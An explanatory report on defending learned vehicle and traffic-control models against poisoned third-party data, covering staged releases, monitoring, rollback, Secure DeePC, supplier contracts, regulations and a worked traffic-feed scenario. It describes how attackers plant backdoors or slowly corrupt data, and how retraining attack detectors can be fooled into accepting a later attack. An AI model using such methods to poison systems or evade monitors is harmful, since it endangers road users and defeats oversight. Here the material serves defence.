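In a staged release, the operator first installs a new model in a small part of the fleet. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive 50 kilometres a day, or 50,000 kilometres in total. A fault that causes one dangerous manoeuvre every 10,000 kilometres will appear about five times on the first day. A fault that causes one every 10 million kilometres will take an average of 200 days to appear, although it would appear about five times a day in a fleet of a million cars. A staged release therefore limits the harm from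 common faults much better than the harm from rare faults or backdoors.

The operator can reduce the risk further by first running the new model in the background, where it makes predictions but doesn't control the car. Engineers can then examine cases where the old and new models disagree. This comparison may miss mistakes that both models learned from the same poisoned data.

#### Monitoring for poisoning

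Monitoring continues after the release, but how quickly third-party data changes is a weak guide to the cause. NSA and its partners suggest that gradual changes are more likely to be drift, meaning that the world or the instruments have changed, while abrupt ones are more likely to be an attack. However, an attacker can proceed slowly, and a firmware update can cause a sudden change. One of the guidance's examples of drift, a data field that switches from miles to kilometres, would also be abrupt. Comparing the feed with an independent source gives better evidence about the cause.

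Bad data can also corrupt monitoring software. NIST cites attack detectors in industrial plants that retrain on operating data to keep up with changes in the plant. An attacker who imitates the signals of a corrupted sensor during training can make the detector classify the later, real attack as normal. The operator should therefore keep some of the monitor's reference data out of routine retraining.

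#### Rollback and removal

Rollback means restoring an earlier model, which is only possible if the operator has kept that model and the software and settings it needs. The previous version may also have been trained on bad data. If a supplier began sending false data in March and the operator finds out in July, the June model is probably affected too. Provenance records show which model was the last one trained without that supplier's false data.

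Restoring that model also loses what later versions learned from honest suppliers, so the operator normally needs to retrain without the bad data. NIST describes poison forensics, which traces a harmful output back to the training samples responsible for it. If the operator trains a separate model on each of nine equal partitions and keeps each supplier's data within one partition, removing one supplier's data requires retraining only one model, which takes about a ninth of the original computation.

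Other repairs are less certain to work. NIST lists pruning, which removes parts of a network, and fine-tuning, which trains it further on clean data. Some backdoors survive when engineers fine-tune only the last layers. In federated learning, most backdoors fade once the attacker's devices stop taking part, but those in rarely used parameters last longer.

### Secure DeePC

Alongside their impossibility results, Shinohara and colleagues propose Secure DeePC, which restores a damaged record instead of discarding it. It builds on data-enabled predictive control (DeePC), which plans directly from recordings of a machine. DeePC cuts the recording into overlapping stretches, each with an earlier and a later part. It then looks for weights that make the weighted sum of the earlier parts match what the machine has just done. If the machine is linear, applying the same weights to the later parts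 gives a valid prediction. The controller then chooses commands whose predicted results follow the target and stay within the limits. If an attacker has altered the recorded readings, the predictions are wrong.

Secure DeePC works as follows:

1. The controller starts with only the protected commands and readings. It adds a small random signal to its commands so that the live data becomes varied enough to learn from.
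2. From the live measurements, it learns how the unprotected reading depends on recent commands and protected readings.
3. It applies that relationship to the protected part of the old recording and calculates what the unprotected readings should have been.
4. It returns to full operation with the rebuilt recording and enforces the limits on all readings.

To illustrate the third step, suppose live tests of the brake with a false force log give 12 kN at 40 bar and 18 kN at 60 bar, so the brake produces 0.3 kN per bar.

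| Protected pressure log | Stored force log | Rebuilt force | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 bar | 10 kN | 15 kN | −5 kN |
| 100 bar | 20 kN | 30 kN | −10 kN |
| 75 bar | 15 kN | 22.5 kN | −7.5 kN |

The rebuilt values are the true ones, and the last column is the attacker's change.

The method has demanding conditions. The machine must be linear and free of measurement noise, and the protected readings must be enough to determine its internal state. The original recording must include sufficiently varied commands, and the controller must be able to find commands that satisfy every limit, both when it switches to the rebuilt data and afterward. Most importantly for third-party data, the live measurements must not be falsified.

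Shinohara and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cart that balances a pendulum. They protected the stored records of the cart's position and the pendulum's angle, but falsified the record of the cart's speed. In 20 trials with different starting positions, ordinary DeePC lost control every time. A version that used only protected data followed its target well but broke the 1 m/s speed limit because it had no usable record of speed. Secure DeePC also broke that limit briefly at the start, but respected all the limits once it had rebuilt the record. With the settings used in the test, the theory guarantees enough variety in the commands after 39 steps, or 3.9 seconds. Such an early violation might be unacceptable for a brake, even if it is harmless for a cart.

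A buyer of traffic data rarely meets the condition about live measurements, because the same supplier usually provides both the archive and the live feed. The buyer could adapt the idea by placing its own detectors on a road for a few weeks and using them to correct the older records. The corrected record would only be an estimate, because traffic data is noisy and the relationship between phone speeds and detector speeds can change.

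### What a contract can require

Many of these controls need the supplier's cooperation. A useful contract would cover at least four subjects.

| Subject | Possible term | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | The supplier states the bias and mean absolute error for each type of road, and how and when it measured them | Accuracy on roads where nobody made a comparison |
| Notice of changes | The supplier gives 30 days' notice of changes to firmware, units or filters, and delivers old and new values side by side for a time | Changes that the supplier does not know about |
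| Audit | The buyer or an independent auditor can compare a random sample with the original records | Errors made before the first record |
| Liability | The supplier pays for investigation and retraining if it breaks the contract | Costs above the agreed limit |

Liability limits can make a supplier's promise to compensate the buyer nearly worthless. If a feed costs €50,000 a year, the contract limits damages to one year's fee and a poisoned model costs €2 million to replace, the supplier pays at most 2.5% of the loss. The buyer has reason to negotiate notice and audit rights too, because they can reduce the loss. It also needs a deadline for the supplier to report a break-in and a right to keep affected records as evidence.

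NSA and its partners recommend asking suppliers to formally certify that their data contains nothing they know to be compromised. A supplier that never checks for tampering can honestly sign such a statement, because it covers only what the supplier knows. An operator that collects data from millions of drivers' phones can't negotiate calibration or audit terms with each driver, so it has to rely more on technical limits.

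### Laws, standards and official guidance

Rules that protect a vehicle from intruders do not necessarily require anyone to verify data from other vehicles.

#### Voluntary guidance

The agencies' advice on AI data is voluntary. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors, owners of national security systems, US federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance, which recommends retesting a model each time new data enters it. NIST's taxonomy isn't binding either. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Adversarial Machine Learning* as a common language to inform future standards and practice guides.

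#### Vehicle rules and standards

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) has legal force and sets cybersecurity conditions for type approval, the official permission a vehicle model needs before sale in the countries that apply the rule. The manufacturer must assess risks, including those from suppliers and external systems, and protect the vehicle against them. At least once a year, it must report on attacks and on whether its protections still work. The original text dates from 22 January 2021, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 155*.

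The regulation's list of threats includes malicious V2X messages, Sybil attacks and information from untrusted sources. It requires vehicles to verify that messages are authentic and unaltered, to counter malicious messages and untrusted sources, and to store cryptographic keys securely, to counter Sybil attacks. A certified car's report of a nonexistent obstacle would still pass the authenticity check, and a car with securely stored keys could still pose as several cars by using several valid pseudonyms. The list doesn't require vehicles to check whether messages are true, though it includes a remark that comparing different sources could help against manipulated data.

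The manufacturer's duty may still go beyond the list. If a listed protection is insufficient for a risk the manufacturer has identified, UNECE requires another appropriate one. A manufacturer whose assessment finds that certified cars can send false reports of obstacles must therefore address that risk, although the regulation does not say how. This reading fits the conclusion of a regulators' workshop, reported in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022), that the list should not become a checklist.

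Manufacturers can use ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for vehicle cybersecurity, to organise this work. Its requirements closely match those of Regulation 155, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles and includes requirements for datasets throughout their use. It is more relevant than ISO/SAE 21434 to whether training data is suitable, but less relevant to whether someone can attack the vehicle.

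UN Regulation 156, which covers software updates, requires a vehicle to restore the previous version or enter a safe state if an update fails. A poisoned model that installs correctly does not count as a failed update, so the manufacturer needs its own plan for rolling it back.

#### EU laws on AI and data

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures against manipulated training data and against inputs designed to cause mistakes. For systems that continue to learn, providers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs become future inputs. The Act classifies safety components used to manage road traffic as high-risk, and these could include a learned signal controller. Article 15 does not apply directly to type-approved vehicles, but the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules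 about AI.

The EU Data Act mainly concerns access. Owners of connected products, including cars, can obtain the data their products generate and have it sent to another company. The data must be of the same quality as the holder's own copy, so a faulty sensor's errors can be passed on with it. The Act also limits unfair terms that one business imposes on another. For instance, a supplier can't impose a term giving it the sole right to decide whether its data meets the contract.

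| Document | Binds | From | Reaches type-approved vehicles? | Duty to verify data from others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA and partners' guidance | Nobody | Published May 2025 | Only if a manufacturer adopts it | Recommended |
| NIST taxonomy | Nobody | Published March 2025 | Only as background | None; it describes methods |
| UNECE Regulation 155 | Manufacturers seeking type approval | In the EU, July 2022 for new types and July 2024 for all new vehicles | Yes | Origin and integrity; truth only if the risk assessment requires it |
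| ISO/SAE 21434 | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Published 2021 | Yes, voluntarily | Through risk assessment |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Published December 2024 | Yes, voluntarily | Covers the suitability of datasets |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Mainly providers of high-risk AI | December 2027 for road-traffic systems, after a postponement | Not directly | Measures against poisoning and manipulated input |
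| EU Data Act | Mainly makers of connected products and holders of their data | September 2025, with some duties later | Yes, as connected products | None |

### One purchased traffic feed

Suppose a city buys a feed of traffic speeds on 400 roads, has its own detectors on 40 of them, and uses the data in a learned traffic signal controller. An intruder in the supplier's cloud changes the reported evening speed from 40 to 20 km/h on one street that has no detector. The supplier signs the altered data, so the signature is valid, and 20 km/h is a plausible speed.

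The city gives the supplier's data no more than 30% of the weight in its speed estimate. Bus positions and the street's usual speed both indicate 40 km/h, so the combined estimate is 34 km/h. The controller may extend a green light by at most five seconds based on this feed. Drivers on the side streets wait slightly longer, but no large jam forms.

New data stays in quarantine for four weeks. Each week the city moves portable detectors to ten different roads out of the 360 that have no permanent detectors, so it has only an 11% chance of checking the altered street before the quarantine ends. It misses the street, and the false speeds enter training. The new model performs normally on the 40 roads with permanent detectors. The city then releases it in one district, where nobody notices a few extra seconds of green light.

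Three months later, bus drivers complain about the signals. A portable detector measures 40 km/h on the street, so the city switches off the feed and restores the last model trained before the first altered batch. The city uses its provenance records to identify the later batches and retrains the model without them. The contract lets an auditor compare the delivered speeds with the supplier's original phone records, and the comparison shows that the speeds were changed in the supplier's cloud.

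Regulation 155 did not require the city to check the feed, because the city doesn't manufacture vehicles. If the controller counts as a safety component, Article 15 of the AI Act could require its provider to protect it against this kind of poisoning from December 2027. Until then, the city's claim against the supplier depends largely on the contract, which limits the payment for retraining to one year's fee.
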